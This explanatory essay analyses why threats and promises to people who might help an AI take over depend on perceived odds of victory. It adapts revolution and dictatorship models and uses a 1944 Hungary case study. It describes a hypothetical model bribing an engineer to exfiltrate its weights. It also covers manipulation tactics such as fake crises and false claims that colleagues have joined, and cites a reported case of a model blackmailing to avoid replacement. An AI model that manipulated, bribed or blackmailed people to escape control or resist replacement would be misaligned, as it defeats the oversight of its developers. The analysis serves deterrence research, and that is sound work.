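# Why threats and promises to people who might help an AI take over depend on who wins

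## What does a person weigh when deciding whether to help an AI take over?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human affairs that people can no longer take back. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent training AI models on human feedback, defined it in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes. In a takeover, the AI systems "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

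An AI that starts out on a company's computers may need people's help to take over, for example to grant it access, copy a file or ignore an alarm. The AI can try to recruit them with promises, and the human side can try to deter them with threats, but each side can usually follow through only if it wins. A person deciding whom to help therefore has to guess who will win.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company has access to the weights of its newest model, the numbers that make up the trained system. The company uses this model for its own research. The model asks her to copy its weights to a server outside the company and promises her a billion dollars in return. It doesn't have the money, but it says that it will once it and its copies control the economy, and that it will then remember who helped. The engineer knows that if the plan fails and investigators trace the copy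 to her, she will probably go to prison.

The model in this story is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users. A helper is a person who knowingly helps a misaligned AI take control from humans, and the engineer becomes one if she knowingly does what the model asks. If she refuses and stays on the human side, she is a loyalist. Her perceived odds, *p*, are the probability she assigns to an AI victory. She acts on this estimate, which may be far from the true probability.

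### The four deferred payments

The billion dollars and the prison sentence would both come after the contest, and each would come only if the side that promised it had won. Each side can also make a promise or threat to people who refuse to help the AI, which adds two more consequences of this kind.

| | If the AI wins | If humans win |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper** | The AI rewards her | Humans punish her |
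| **Loyalist** | The AI punishes her | Humans reward her |

Everything in the AI's column gives the engineer a reason to help, and everything in the human column gives her a reason to refuse. As her perceived odds rise, the AI's column counts for more and the human column for less. At some value of *p*, the break-even odds, helping and refusing are worth the same to her.

An AI may need only a handful of well-placed people, so it can promise each of them an enormous reward. Humanity cannot make billions of loyal people rich, and nearly all of them will never have received an offer to refuse. It would have to limit rewards to a narrower group, such as people who were approached and reported it. Punishment is easier to scale, because if few people help the AI, there are few to punish, and if the threat deters everyone, there is no one to punish.

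The table leaves out some of what the engineer weighs. The AI might send her money today or threaten to publish her private messages tonight, and her employer might dismiss her next week. These immediate rewards and penalties arrive before anyone knows who will win, so she doesn't discount them by each side's chance of winning. Her conscience and what her family would think of her also matter whoever wins.

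Christiano told his audience that many people would be reasonably likely to die during an AI takeover or shortly after it. The engineer and everyone she loves could be among them, but this risk counts against helping only to the extent that her help makes the takeover more likely. If she comes to believe that the AI will win whatever she does, she faces the same risk whether or not she helps, and the main thing left to weigh is how she will be treated afterwards. The AI therefore benefits greatly if she believes its victory is inevitable, even if it isn't.

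### Bribes, arguments and lies

The engineer's situation is close to one described in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025), where an AI that a leading company uses internally wants to escape its restrictions, for instance by getting its weights onto an outside server. The AI could bribe employees by promising them future rewards. According to the paper, such companies attract talented and very ambitious people, and a small fraction of them might compromise security for "extreme personal gain" in a deal with the AI.

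They do not estimate that fraction, and they ran no experiment on bribery. The fraction would not have to be large. In a company of 2,000 people, one in 500 is four people, and the AI may talk to all 2,000 every day.

Bribery is one part of a wider scheme in which Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into incentives, persuasion and deception:

- Incentives change what a person stands to gain or lose, so that doing what the AI wants becomes rational. A bribe is an inducement; blackmail or a threat is coercion.
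- Persuasion changes beliefs or values through argument. The argument may give apparently good reasons, or it may exploit emotion, social pressure or known biases in human judgement.
- Deception plants a false belief, either by a direct lie or by leaving out something the person needed to know.

All four payments in the table are incentives. The other two methods can affect the engineer's decision by changing the odds she uses to weight those payments. In an appendix, Dassanayake and colleagues list several dozen techniques, including inventing or exaggerating a crisis to create urgency and creating a false impression that many people already support a position. An AI that used both could tell the engineer that the company lost control last week and that half her team has already joined it. If she believed this, her estimate of the AI's odds would jump, even though its real position had not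 changed. The list also includes deceptive inducement, an attractive offer that is a lie. A deferred reward suits this tactic because she cannot inspect it before she acts, and it is hard to know whether a victorious AI would deliver it.

The evidence that AI systems would behave this way is better for coercion and persuasion than for bribery. In Anthropic's own tests, which the paper cites, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. In other studies the paper reviews, GPT-4 did better than human opponents in 64% of structured debates when it adapted its arguments to a few facts about the listener, and personalised conversations with GPT-4 Turbo weakened entrenched conspiracy beliefs by about 20% for at least two months. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the figures are best read as lower bounds. None of the studies tested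 offering someone a large sum of money to betray an employer. According to Dassanayake and colleagues, as of mid-2025 nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate a person into helping it disable oversight or steal its own weights.

### Who is listening to the threat?

A threat of later punishment is aimed at someone who weighs the gains against the risks, as the engineer in the example does. She would help for enough money, but she fears prison, and a change in either the payments or the odds could change her mind. Much of what follows about deterrence applies to her, but it applies less well to people who would do the same thing for other reasons.

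Suppose a colleague copies the weights because the AI has told him it needs them for a safety evaluation. He has not decided to help an AI take over, and he is not a helper under the definition above. A penalty for siding with an AI can't deter him, because he doesn't think he is doing so. A penalty that also covered negligence could at most make him check more carefully.

Someone being blackmailed by an AI knows what he is doing, or at least knows that he shouldn't be doing it. The AI threatens him with an immediate penalty if he refuses, and a human threat adds a later penalty if he helps. The human threat can backfire, because once he has done the AI one small favour, the AI can threaten to expose it, and a harsher human penalty makes that threat stronger. An offer of protection might influence him more than the threat of a longer sentence.

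People who think helping is right are the hardest to threaten. Some of them may care about the AI they work with. Dassanayake and colleagues describe employees who sincerely become passionate advocates for an AI after it persuades them that its welfare matters morally and that it therefore deserves freedoms that current safety measures don't allow. They take no position on whether such claims are true, but point out that an AI could win over these employees even if it used the argument insincerely.

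Others think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that the leading role will inevitably pass from humans to AI, and that people should prepare for this and welcome it instead of trying to keep greater beings subservient. Sutton was not asking anyone to break into a server, and most people who find his argument attractive would presumably never do so. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, sees more danger in such ideas. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) charges that utilitarians (people who judge actions by the total welfare they produce) working at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. This is an opponent's description of what they would be willing to do, so it should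 carry less weight than a statement from one of them.

If such a believer exists, she would care far more about the future of the cosmos than about twenty years in prison or a billion dollars. An opportunist waits until the AI looks likely to win, but a believer has most reason to act when her help could decide who wins. That may be early, when the AI is still weak and human threats are most believable.

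A person may have several reasons to help at once. An engineer might want the money, half believe that the model suffers, and have been lied to about how many colleagues have joined. There is no good evidence on how common each reason would be.

### What people currently believe about the odds

For those who do calculate, the decision depends almost entirely on *p*. During 2026, at least some prominent researchers have become more alarmed in their public statements about the chance of a takeover. In his Toronto lecture, Christiano said that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Wells reports that he puts it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without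 precautions that slow them down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking as a private citizen.

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI systems' reliability lags far behind their capabilities, and that this gap protects against a sudden takeover for now, though he does not expect the gap to last.

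Assessments of particular models sound more reassuring than Christiano's forecast. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. Their findings don't really contradict Christiano, because they reviewed models that existed in July 2026 and his forecast includes whatever the industry builds next.

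In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 73% of US adults were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The poll doesn't measure *p*, because a person can be very concerned about something she thinks has a 2% chance of happening.

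None of these sources measures what a potential helper would believe in a crisis, partly because nobody can measure the underlying risk well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for telling whether AI systems might try to seize control. Even a perfect forecast of takeover would not give the engineer the probability she needs, because it combines the chance that some AI makes a serious attempt with the chance that the attempt succeeds. If, purely for illustration, the chance of an attempt is 20% and half of all attempts succeed, the forecast is 10%. But the relevant figure for the engineer is 50%, because the AI's offer is on her screen and the attempt has already begun.

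The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) have the same structure. According to them, severe misalignment that is pervasive and undetected is "very unlikely", but if it did exist, catastrophic harm from it is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The first claim can reassure an outsider, but an employee whom the model has just tried to bribe has evidence of such misalignment, and so has to rely on the second.

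The offer is also evidence that the AI could lose without her help, since an AI that was sure to win anyway would have little reason to ask.

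## How do the odds of an AI victory change the force of threats and promises?

A short formula can describe the engineer's choice if we assume that her help doesn't change who wins. This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple and suits the many people who would each add very little to an AI's chances. It is doubtful for someone whose access the AI needs, and dropping it changes the result.

### The break-even odds

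Suppose the engineer can measure all four deferred rewards and punishments on one scale of value to her. The AI's reward for helping is worth *R*, and its punishment for refusing has severity *A*. The human reward for loyalty is worth *L*, and the human punishment for helping has severity *S*, but she suffers it only if investigators catch her, which has probability *c*. Helping may also bring an immediate penalty, whose expected size *k* is its severity multiplied by the chance that she suffers it before the contest is over.

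- Helping is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*cS* − *k*.
- Refusing is worth (1 − *p*)*L* − *pA*.

Subtracting the value of refusing from the value of helping leaves *p*(*R* + *A*) − (1 − *p*)(*cS* + *L*) − *k*. Let *G* stand for *R* + *A*, which is what helping gains her if the AI wins: the reward plus the punishment she avoids. Let *F* stand for *cS* + *L*, which is what helping costs her if humans win: the expected punishment plus the loyalty reward she gives up. Helping then pays when

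*pG* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *k* > 0.

For example, the AI's reward might be worth 80 to her and its punishment of loyalists −20, so *G* is 80 + 20 = 100. If prison is worth −300, investigators have a 30% chance of catching her, and the human reward for loyalty is worth 10, then *F* is 0.3 × 300 + 10 = 100.

If there is no immediate penalty, the break-even odds are *F*/(*F* + *G*). With both stakes at 100, they are 50%, so she helps if she thinks the AI is more likely than not to win. To deter her when the probability of an AI victory is *p*, the penalty *F* must be at least *Gp*/(1 − *p*). With *G* at 100, that is 100 at even odds, and it rises more and more steeply as the AI's odds improve.

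| Perceived odds of an AI victory | Deferred penalty *F* needed, with no immediate penalty | Immediate penalty *k* needed, with *F* fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | 400 | 60 |
| 90% | 900 | 80 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 98 |

Real penalties have a ceiling, because a court can impose nothing harsher than life in prison or, in some countries, death. If the worst thing a human court could do to the engineer were worth −1,000 to her, and she were certain of being caught, *F* would be 1,010 and her break-even odds would be about 91%. If the AI's odds of winning were higher than that, no deferred penalty would deter her. With a 30% chance of being caught, the same penalty would no longer deter her above about 76%.

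When the engineer is nearly certain that the AI will win, slightly lowering that estimate can deter more than greatly increasing the legal penalty. At 95% the required penalty is 1,900, so evidence that lowered the engineer's estimate from 95% to 90% would do slightly more for deterrence than doubling *F*.

### Immediate penalties keep their force

An extra unit of deferred penalty counts as only 1 − *p* units to the person deciding, while an extra unit of immediate penalty counts in full at any odds. At 90%, one unit imposed now deters as much as ten units threatened for later. The last column of the table shows this difference. At 90%, the human side could deter the engineer by raising *F* from 100 to 900 or by adding an immediate penalty of 80.

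The immediate penalty needed to deter her never exceeds 100, even if she is certain that the AI will win, because 100 is the most she can gain by helping. With an immediate penalty of *k*, the break-even odds are (*F* + *k*)/(*F* + *G*). Once *k* is as large as *G*, the break-even odds reach 100%, and helping isn't worthwhile for her whatever she believes about who will win.

Immediate deterrence is still hard. Because *k* is an expected value, if the chance of catching her in time is one in five, the penalty must be worth 400 to give a *k* of 80. That chance also depends on how long the contest lasts. If a takeover lasts only a weekend, her employer has only that weekend to notice what she did and act on it. And if the AI promises her something she values at 10,000, the immediate penalty may have to approach 10,000 too.

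### The AI's promises fade in the same way

By the same formula, the AI must offer a *G* of more than *F*(1 − *p*)/*p* to win her over. If *F* is 100, *G* must exceed 100 at even odds, 900 if she gives the AI a 10% chance of winning, and 9,900 if she gives it a 1% chance. *G* includes the AI's threat to punish loyalists, so a lower chance of an AI victory weakens that threat as well as the promised reward.

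A weak AI therefore has the same difficulty as a government that people expect to fall. It could get round this by paying in advance. In the formula, an immediate payment works like a negative *k*, so if both deferred stakes are 100 and the AI's odds of winning are 10%, a payment today of more than 80 would be enough. The model in the engineer's story has no money, so it can only promise a later reward, which is worth less because the model is unlikely to win. The engineer should also multiply the value of that promise by the chance that the model would keep its word after winning.

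### Tullock's rebels and the people who fight them

Economists worked out most of this logic for revolutions. *The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) introduced the basic model, and *Incentives to Revolt* (Tuncer, 2010) sets out its equations. In the model, a vicious and corrupt ruler governs an imaginary country, Ruritania, and a revolution would replace him with a good government. Each citizen can join the rebels, join the ruler's forces or do nothing.

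Better government would benefit everyone, including people who stayed at home, and one more rebel hardly changes the chance of getting it. Tullock therefore leaves this shared benefit out of the calculation and counts only private payoffs. Rebels and defenders of the government are rewarded if their side wins and punished if it loses. Both also risk injury in the fighting and get what Tullock calls entertainment value from taking part.

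Subtracting the defender's payoff from the rebel's cancels out the injuries and the entertainment, if they are the same for both, and leaves *p*(*R* + *A*) − (1 − *p*)(*cS* + *L*). This is the engineer's expression without *k*.

People can also choose to stay out of the fight. Suppose that anyone who takes an active part gains 100 if their side wins and loses 200 if it loses, while bystanders neither gain nor lose. Joining the rebels is then better than staying out only if the rebels' chance of winning is above two in three, and fighting for the government is better than staying out only if that chance is below one in three. Between those odds, someone who weighs only these payoffs stays out. In the AI case, someone who stays out still denies the AI the help it asked for, but if she doesn't report the request, the AI can ask someone else.

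Scholars disagree about how well this describes real revolutions. Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton (2023), in *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution*, use the Russian case to defend Tullock. By their account, public conditions were improving before the First World War, because the ratio of state debt to national income fell between 1894 and 1913, and income inequality was moderate for the period and declining. They argue that private incentives to revolt nonetheless grew, because a growing middle class had something to gain from a new regime and military defeat made the old one look weak. They draw on a 1974 paper by Morris Silver, who held that even political concessions can make revolt more likely, because potential rebels see them as a sign of weakness.

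The argument is suggestive, but Dempster and colleagues say they had to weigh these factors through narrative because the data for a statistical analysis don't exist. The same facts fit a rival theory that Tuncer describes, in which improvement raises people's expectations faster than it can meet them. Tuncer doubts that most rebels put private rewards above public aims, and concludes that self-interest alone does not explain sustained revolutionary movements. It is safer to apply Tullock's model to the minority who calculate their own gain than to everyone who joins.

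### What happens when everyone tries to back the winner

A more recent model, in Persico's *A Theory of Non-Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* (2023), includes both deferred and immediate penalties. An incumbent and a challenger compete for citizens' open support. Each promises every citizen a benefit, and the winner takes back some or all of it from those who backed the loser. The incumbent can also impose a penalty, *k*, on the challenger's supporters during the contest, which they bear even if the challenger wins. If the winner takes back everything, a citizen's break-even odds follow the same formula as the engineer's, (*F* + *k*)/(*F* + *G*), where *F* is the incumbent's promise and *G* the challenger's.

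Persico then gives all the citizens very accurate information about how vulnerable the incumbent is. Nearly all of them become almost certain who will win, and they support that side even if the other side promised them more. Someone who interviewed them might conclude that the promises and penalties had no effect.

Threats and promises still matter because they determine how vulnerable the incumbent has to be before everyone switches. In the model, vulnerability ranges from 0, where the incumbent is safe even if everyone opposes it, to 1, where it falls even if everyone supports it. With both promises at 100 and no immediate penalty, citizens abandon the incumbent once its vulnerability passes 0.5. An immediate penalty of 50 raises that threshold to 0.75. Without the penalty, the incumbent would have to triple its own promise, from 100 to 300, to get the same result.

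The immediate penalty also affects whom the challenger should make promises to. A citizen who is promised less than the penalty will never join him, so a challenger with limited resources should promise a lot to a few people and nothing to the rest. If the incumbent promises everyone 100 and the immediate penalty is 50, the challenger should concentrate his promises in this way whenever he has less than about 137 to offer per citizen. An AI that concentrates on a handful of insiders would be doing something similar, though perhaps for a different reason, because an AI that promises shares of the whole world economy may not run out of resources as Persico's challenger does.

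### The vizier who can save the ruler

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), say outright what Tullock's equations imply: a dictator's power to punish traitors depends on his own survival. They study a vizier, a close adviser whom the dictator's enemy tries to bribe. He stays loyal if

*B* ≤ *w* + (1 − *θ*) × ((1 − *q*)/*q*) × (*w* − *w*<sub>b</sub>).

*B* is the enemy's bribe, which the vizier receives only if the plot succeeds, and *q* is the probability that it succeeds once he has joined. His pay for loyalty is *w*, and *w*<sub>b</sub> is what he ends up with if the plot fails and the dictator punishes him. The term 1 − *θ* acts as the probability that a surviving dictator punishes him, since the dictator may never find out that he joined. The right-hand side is the vizier's ordinary pay plus an allowance for the risk of punishment.

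Let his pay be 100 and a traitor's fate −400, and give a surviving dictator a 50% chance of finding him out. The gap between loyalty and punishment is 500, and half of that is 250. The remaining factor, (1 − *q*)/*q*, depends only on the plot's chances:

- At 20% it equals 4, so the punishment term is 1,000 and the vizier refuses any bribe up to 1,100.
- At 50% it equals 1, and he refuses up to 350.
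- At 90% it equals one ninth, and he refuses up to about 128.
- At 99% the punishment term has shrunk to about 2.5, and a bribe of 103 is enough to buy him.

As *q* approaches 1, the punishment term shrinks to zero, however severe the punishment is. The vizier's pay of 100 stays in the formula, so he refuses any bribe smaller than that even if the plot is certain to succeed with his help. An ordinary citizen who expects the ruler to fall would ignore the ruler's promises. The vizier does not, because in this model he can save the ruler by staying loyal and so make sure he gets paid.

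A well-informed vizier can be more dangerous to the dictator, because he can tell a strong plot from a weak one. Suppose that half of all plots have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, and that the enemy offers 200. A vizier who can't tell them apart gives every plot a 50% chance and would refuse anything up to 350, so he is always loyal. A competent one turns down the weak plots but joins the strong ones, for which his price is only 128. Egorov and Sonin use this to explain why dictators, especially vulnerable ones, choose mediocre advisers. With a bribe of 400, however, the competent vizier would be the less likely traitor, because he would still join only the strong plots while the ignorant one would join them all. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) extends the problem over many periods. In each period the subordinate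 chooses a level of loyalty, which determines the dictator's chance of survival.

The engineer is probably somewhere between the citizen and the vizier. The people who know most about a model's real capabilities may also have the access it needs, which is worrying if the model is strong. But an engineer also has more to lose by helping the AI when her help matters more.

With her original numbers and no immediate penalty, if the AI has a 90% chance of winning when she helps and a 30% chance when she refuses, helping is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 90 = 63 and refusing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Based on these rewards and punishments alone, she should help. But a takeover might also kill her and her family, and helping raises the chance of one by 60 percentage points. She should refuse if she rates the takeover itself, apart from these rewards and punishments, below about −103 on her scale.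 Most people would presumably rate the deaths of their families well below that. This reason to refuse disappears if she believes that the AI has a 90% chance whatever she does.

### Certain costs and uncertain rewards

In another family of models, the rebels' punishment doesn't depend on who wins. *Inspiring Regime Change* (Morris and Shadmehr 2019) assumes that a person who joins a revolution bears a cost *C* whether or not the regime falls, and gets a benefit *B* only if it does. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth *pB* − *C*, so a person breaks even when *p* = *C*/*B*. If the benefit is 100, a cost of 90 deters someone who gives the revolution a 90% chance, and a cost of 99 deters someone who gives it 99%. In Tullock's model, deterring them would take penalties of 900 and 9,900.

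The two models differ in when the burden falls. Morris and Shadmehr consider the effort of taking part and the repression people risk while the regime is still in place, while Egorov and Sonin consider what a dictator does to traitors after he has survived. Which model fits threats against an AI's helpers therefore depends on how much of the punishment humans can deliver before the contest ends, and both can be right about different penalties for the same act.

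The rewards in Morris and Shadmehr's model are mostly psychological, such as the pleasure of having been part of a movement that made history. A leader can inspire a limited amount of this feeling, and decides how much effort to ask for in exchange. Suppose that the greatest reward is worth 100 units of effort, and that people's estimates of the chance of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the leader asks for 80 units, only people who put the odds at 80% or higher agree, and effort averages 16 units per person across the whole population. If the leader asks for 20, four in five people agree, but the average is still 16. Asking for 50 brings in the more optimistic half and raises the average to 25, the most the leader can get.

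When each extra bit of effort is harder to give than the last, the best scheme sets different levels of effort for different people. The more optimistic half still form a vanguard who all do the maximum, while the more doubtful do less or nothing. An AI could follow the same logic by asking a sceptical employee only to ignore an alarm and a convinced one to hand over the weights.

An AI takeover differs from the revolution in Morris and Shadmehr's model in two important ways. In a revolution everyone's efforts add up, but a hundred people ignoring alarms may help an AI less than one person copying its weights. The revolution's leader must also offer everyone the same terms, because the leader can't see who is optimistic, whereas an AI that talks to each employee every day could form a fair idea of what each one believes and adjust its offer to suit.

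### What the simple formula leaves out

The engineer's formula assumes that one side wins completely and leaves the other powerless. A contest could also end in stalemate, with an AI holding some data centres and a lot of money while human courts still function elsewhere. In that case the AI could pay its helpers and the courts could punish them. Instead of *p*/(1 − *p*), the formula should then use the chance that the AI can pay divided by the chance that humans can punish. If the AI could pay in 90% of outcomes and humans could punish in 30% of them, a *G* of 100 would require a deferred penalty of 300, not 900. If the contest left the AI unable to pay and humans unable to punish, both the promise and the threat would lose force.

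The formula also works in units of value, and people do not value money in proportion to its amount. Suppose the value of a sum to the engineer rises with its square root, so that a hundred times the money is worth ten times as much to her. If a million dollars would just win her over at even odds, then at 10% the AI must offer nine times the value, which takes 81 million dollars. At 1% it must offer about 9.8 billion. Someone with these preferences is therefore expensive for a weak AI to recruit, but an AI with good odds can recruit her for a moderate sum.

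Conscience weighs on a person whoever wins, so it acts like an immediate penalty. At 90% odds and with both deferred stakes at 100, the engineer will refuse if helping would trouble her conscience by more than 80. For someone who believes in the AI's cause, conscience acts like an immediate reward for helping. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, review fifty years of economic models of revolution and point out that some leaders fit them badly. In January 1917 Lenin told young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and by the end of that year he was in power. If he meant what he said, he was working for a cause from which he expected no deferred reward. But a speech to young followers is weak evidence of what he privately expected.

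The stakes and the odds are also not independent, although the formula assumes they are. Tuncer describes a model by the economist John Roemer in which a tsar sets penalties for joining a revolution and Lenin promises to redistribute incomes. Roemer assumes that harsher penalties make the revolution more likely to succeed, and finds that the tsar never does best by setting every penalty at its maximum. The result depends heavily on that assumption, but the engineer's case illustrates the risk. Raising *F* from 100 to 400 moves her break-even odds from 50% to 80%. If she takes the new law as a sign of panic and raises her estimate of the AI's chance of winning from 45% to 85%, she switches from staying loyal to helping the AI.

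Her estimate also depends on what she thinks other people will do, because each additional helper may improve the AI's chances. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) adds this kind of dependence to Tullock's framework. As people expect more of those around them to be disloyal, the government's chance of survival falls and so does the risk of punishment, which makes disloyalty attractive to more people. Above a critical share of disloyal people, disloyalty spreads until everyone in the group has defected, and below that share it dies out.

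A simplified case with identical insiders shows the size of the effect. The AI has a 10% chance of winning if no insiders are expected to help it, and this chance rises linearly to 100% if all of them are. With both deferred stakes at 100, each insider helps if she expects more than 44% of the others to help. Raising *F* to 400 moves this tipping point to 78%, and raising it to 900 moves it to 89%.

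In Apolte's model, outsiders can manipulate what people expect of one another. If *F* were 100 and an AI falsely told the engineer that half her team had joined it, the lie would push her past the tipping point. If the AI told enough of her colleagues the same thing, they would join too and make it true. Apolte adds that once this process has started, stopping it may require raising penalties by more than a government can enforce. An immediate penalty of 100 would remove the tipping point, but only if the human side could still impose it on that many people at once.

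## Did wartime threats against collaborators lose force when the other side seemed to be winning?

If the engineer's formula is right, people should ignore a threat of later punishment when they expect the side making it to lose, and take it seriously once they expect that side to win. Wars offer a rough test, because both sides threaten collaborators (people who work with an occupying or enemy power) and the likely winner sometimes changes within weeks. But an advancing army also brings soldiers who can arrest people immediately, so someone who changes sides may be responding to the soldiers rather than to a forecast of who will win.

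### Hungary in 1944

Hungary joined the Axis in November 1940. Its government persecuted Jews on its own initiative, but from 1942 it refused German requests to deport them. According to Pastor (2019), in *A New Historical Myth from Hungary*, Prime Minister Miklós Kállay refused because he wanted Hungary to look better to the Western Allies, not out of humanitarian concern. The formula would predict this of a politician who doubted that Germany would win.

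On 19 March 1944 Germany occupied Hungary. It left the regent, Miklós Horthy, in office and made him appoint a pro-German government. Five days later President Roosevelt warned that "none who participate in these acts of savagery shall go unpunished". The War Refugee Board, a US agency founded that January, relied on such warnings because it had almost no other way to influence events there.

Halász (2012), in *Propaganda Versus Genocide*, reconstructed the campaign, partly from the Board's records. Between 24 March and 7 May, American radio broadcast twenty addresses in Hungarian into the country, and aircraft dropped leaflets. The messages threatened perpetrators with trials after the war, asked people to preserve evidence and told them not to take confiscated Jewish property.

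The mass deportations began on 15 May. By 9 July, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Holocaust in Hungary*, German and Hungarian authorities had deported about 437,000 people on 147 trains. Nearly all of them went to Auschwitz-Birkenau, where the SS murdered about 330,000 on arrival. While the deportations were under way, the interior minister told the police to finish them within twenty days. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that he called the Allied warnings "nothing but typical Anglo-Saxon bluff".

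The odds already favoured the Allies, so they can't explain why the threats failed. By the spring of 1944 the Red Army had been pushing Germany back for more than a year. Suppose a Hungarian gendarme gave Germany one chance in five. By the formula, a deferred penalty of 25 would cancel out a deferred reward of 100, and the fear of execution should easily exceed that. But if execution is worth −1,000 to him and he sees only one chance in fifty that the Allies would identify and execute him if they won, the threat counts for 20, which is less than the 25 needed, and he goes ahead. The minister's remark fits this reading. By "bluff" he meant that the Allies would not do what they threatened, not that Germany would win.

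Halász concludes that the threats mostly failed, and several of her reasons concern the penalty people expected. By April the Board had ample information about who was responsible, but its broadcasts rarely named anyone. London newspapers pointed out that similar threats in the First World War had come to nothing. The Allies also had no firm legal basis for their threats. In August 1944 the Board learned that international law had no precedent for treating crimes by an enemy state against its own nationals as war crimes.

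Her other reasons would apply even if everyone had believed the threat. She thinks material gain mattered more to the perpetrators than fear of punishment. Plunder was also an immediate reward. Fanatics such as Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportations, were indifferent to threats. For people intent on the deportations, approaching defeat was a reason to move faster. Hitler, in her account, wanted to win at least his war against the Jews once he sensed that he was losing the larger one. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's dispatch also describes a government hurrying to empty Budapest before Allied bombers cut the railway lines.

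German coercion doesn't explain the scale of Hungarian participation. Eichmann's unit had about 65 men, according to Pastor, while an estimated 200,000 Hungarian gendarmes, police and administrators took part. Pastor also cites an estimate that 170,000 to 180,000 people would have been deported if Hungarian officials had not pressed for more speed. Géza Jeszenszky, a historian and former foreign minister whose book Pastor was attacking, replied in *The Controversy About 1944 in Hungary and the Escape of Budapest's Jews* that the deportations could not have happened without the German occupation. Jeszenszky (2020) adds that ruling by terror doesn't take an enormous army. Both claims could be true if the occupation made the deportations possible and willing Hungarian officials sped them up.

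Halász infers the perpetrators' motives from what they did, so her ranking of greed above fear is a judgement. She believes broadcasts naming individuals would have worked better, but doubts that better broadcasts would have saved many more people. She thinks more could have come from an offer to Hungary's leaders that combined the threat of trials with favourable treatment at the peace talks. Raoul Wallenberg, the Swedish diplomat who rescued Jews in Budapest, also wrote at the time that threats alone would not be enough, and that people who helped Jews deserved at least a promise of future help. In terms of the formula, the Allies offered almost no reward for loyalty and relied entirely on the punishment.

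### Why did Horthy stop the trains?

Horthy ordered a halt to the deportations on 6 or 7 July; historians differ on the date. Allied armies had landed in Normandy a month earlier, and a detailed report on Auschwitz had become public in June. The Pope and the King of Sweden had appealed to him, and a new American note had warned that those responsible would be dealt with. *Auschwitz Transports from Hungary* (2020), an article in the Hungarian Free Press, attributes the order to the military situation and the Allied warnings rather than to any concern for the Jews. A book extract on the blog Far Outliers (2026) singles out the American note as what seemed to focus his attention.

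Edmund Veesenmayer, Germany's representative in Budapest, dismissed Horthy's June protest about the treatment of the Jews as an alibi to show the British and Americans if the war ended badly. His account supports the view that Horthy was making the calculation the formula describes, but Veesenmayer was guessing at Horthy's motives.

The timing fits less well. According to Jeszenszky, Horthy demanded an end to the deportations from Budapest at a council meeting on 26 June, but trains from elsewhere in Hungary kept running for about another ten days. Even after the July order, gendarmes deported 24,000 people from the outskirts of the capital. In mid-August, by Pastor's account, Horthy approved a plan to resume deportations on 25 August, and the authorities abandoned it on the 23rd, when Romania changed sides. The Allies were closer to victory in August than in early July, so if their prospects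 had been Horthy's only reason to stop the deportations, he would have had even more reason not to resume them.

Pastor and several Holocaust historians think that Horthy was mainly protecting his own position. Thousands of gendarmes had gathered in Budapest for the next round of deportations, and he suspected that they were about to overthrow him. There may never have been a plot, but the fear of one would have been enough to make him act. Jeszenszky gives more weight to international pressure and to what Horthy had learned about Auschwitz. Pastor answers that Horthy had known the fate of deported Jews since 1943.

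The bombing of Budapest makes this case even harder to interpret. The city's newspapers rebutted a widespread belief that the raids were retribution for the anti-Jewish measures. Anyone who held this belief would have seen the raids as an immediate penalty. It's unclear whether Horthy believed it.

The Allies' improving chances probably contributed to his decision, but they can't explain all of it. Unlike most of his gendarmes, he was known by name to every Allied government and could stop the operation with an order. He could hardly escape notice, so his chance of being caught, *c* in the formula, was much higher than theirs.

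Later that year Horthy gave way to an immediate threat. On 15 October, with Soviet troops already in Hungary, he announced a ceasefire. The Germans detained him, threatened his son's life and demanded a new government under the fascist Arrow Cross party, and he agreed. Arrow Cross militiamen then shot Jews on the banks of the Danube, despite the near certainty of Germany's defeat and the threat of trials.

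An AI's helpers would probably be few, and a company's access logs might identify them, so they would resemble Horthy more than his gendarmes. A threat of later punishment could work better on them than it did on most perpetrators in Hungary, if they expected humans to win and took the threat seriously.

### New Jersey, 1776–77

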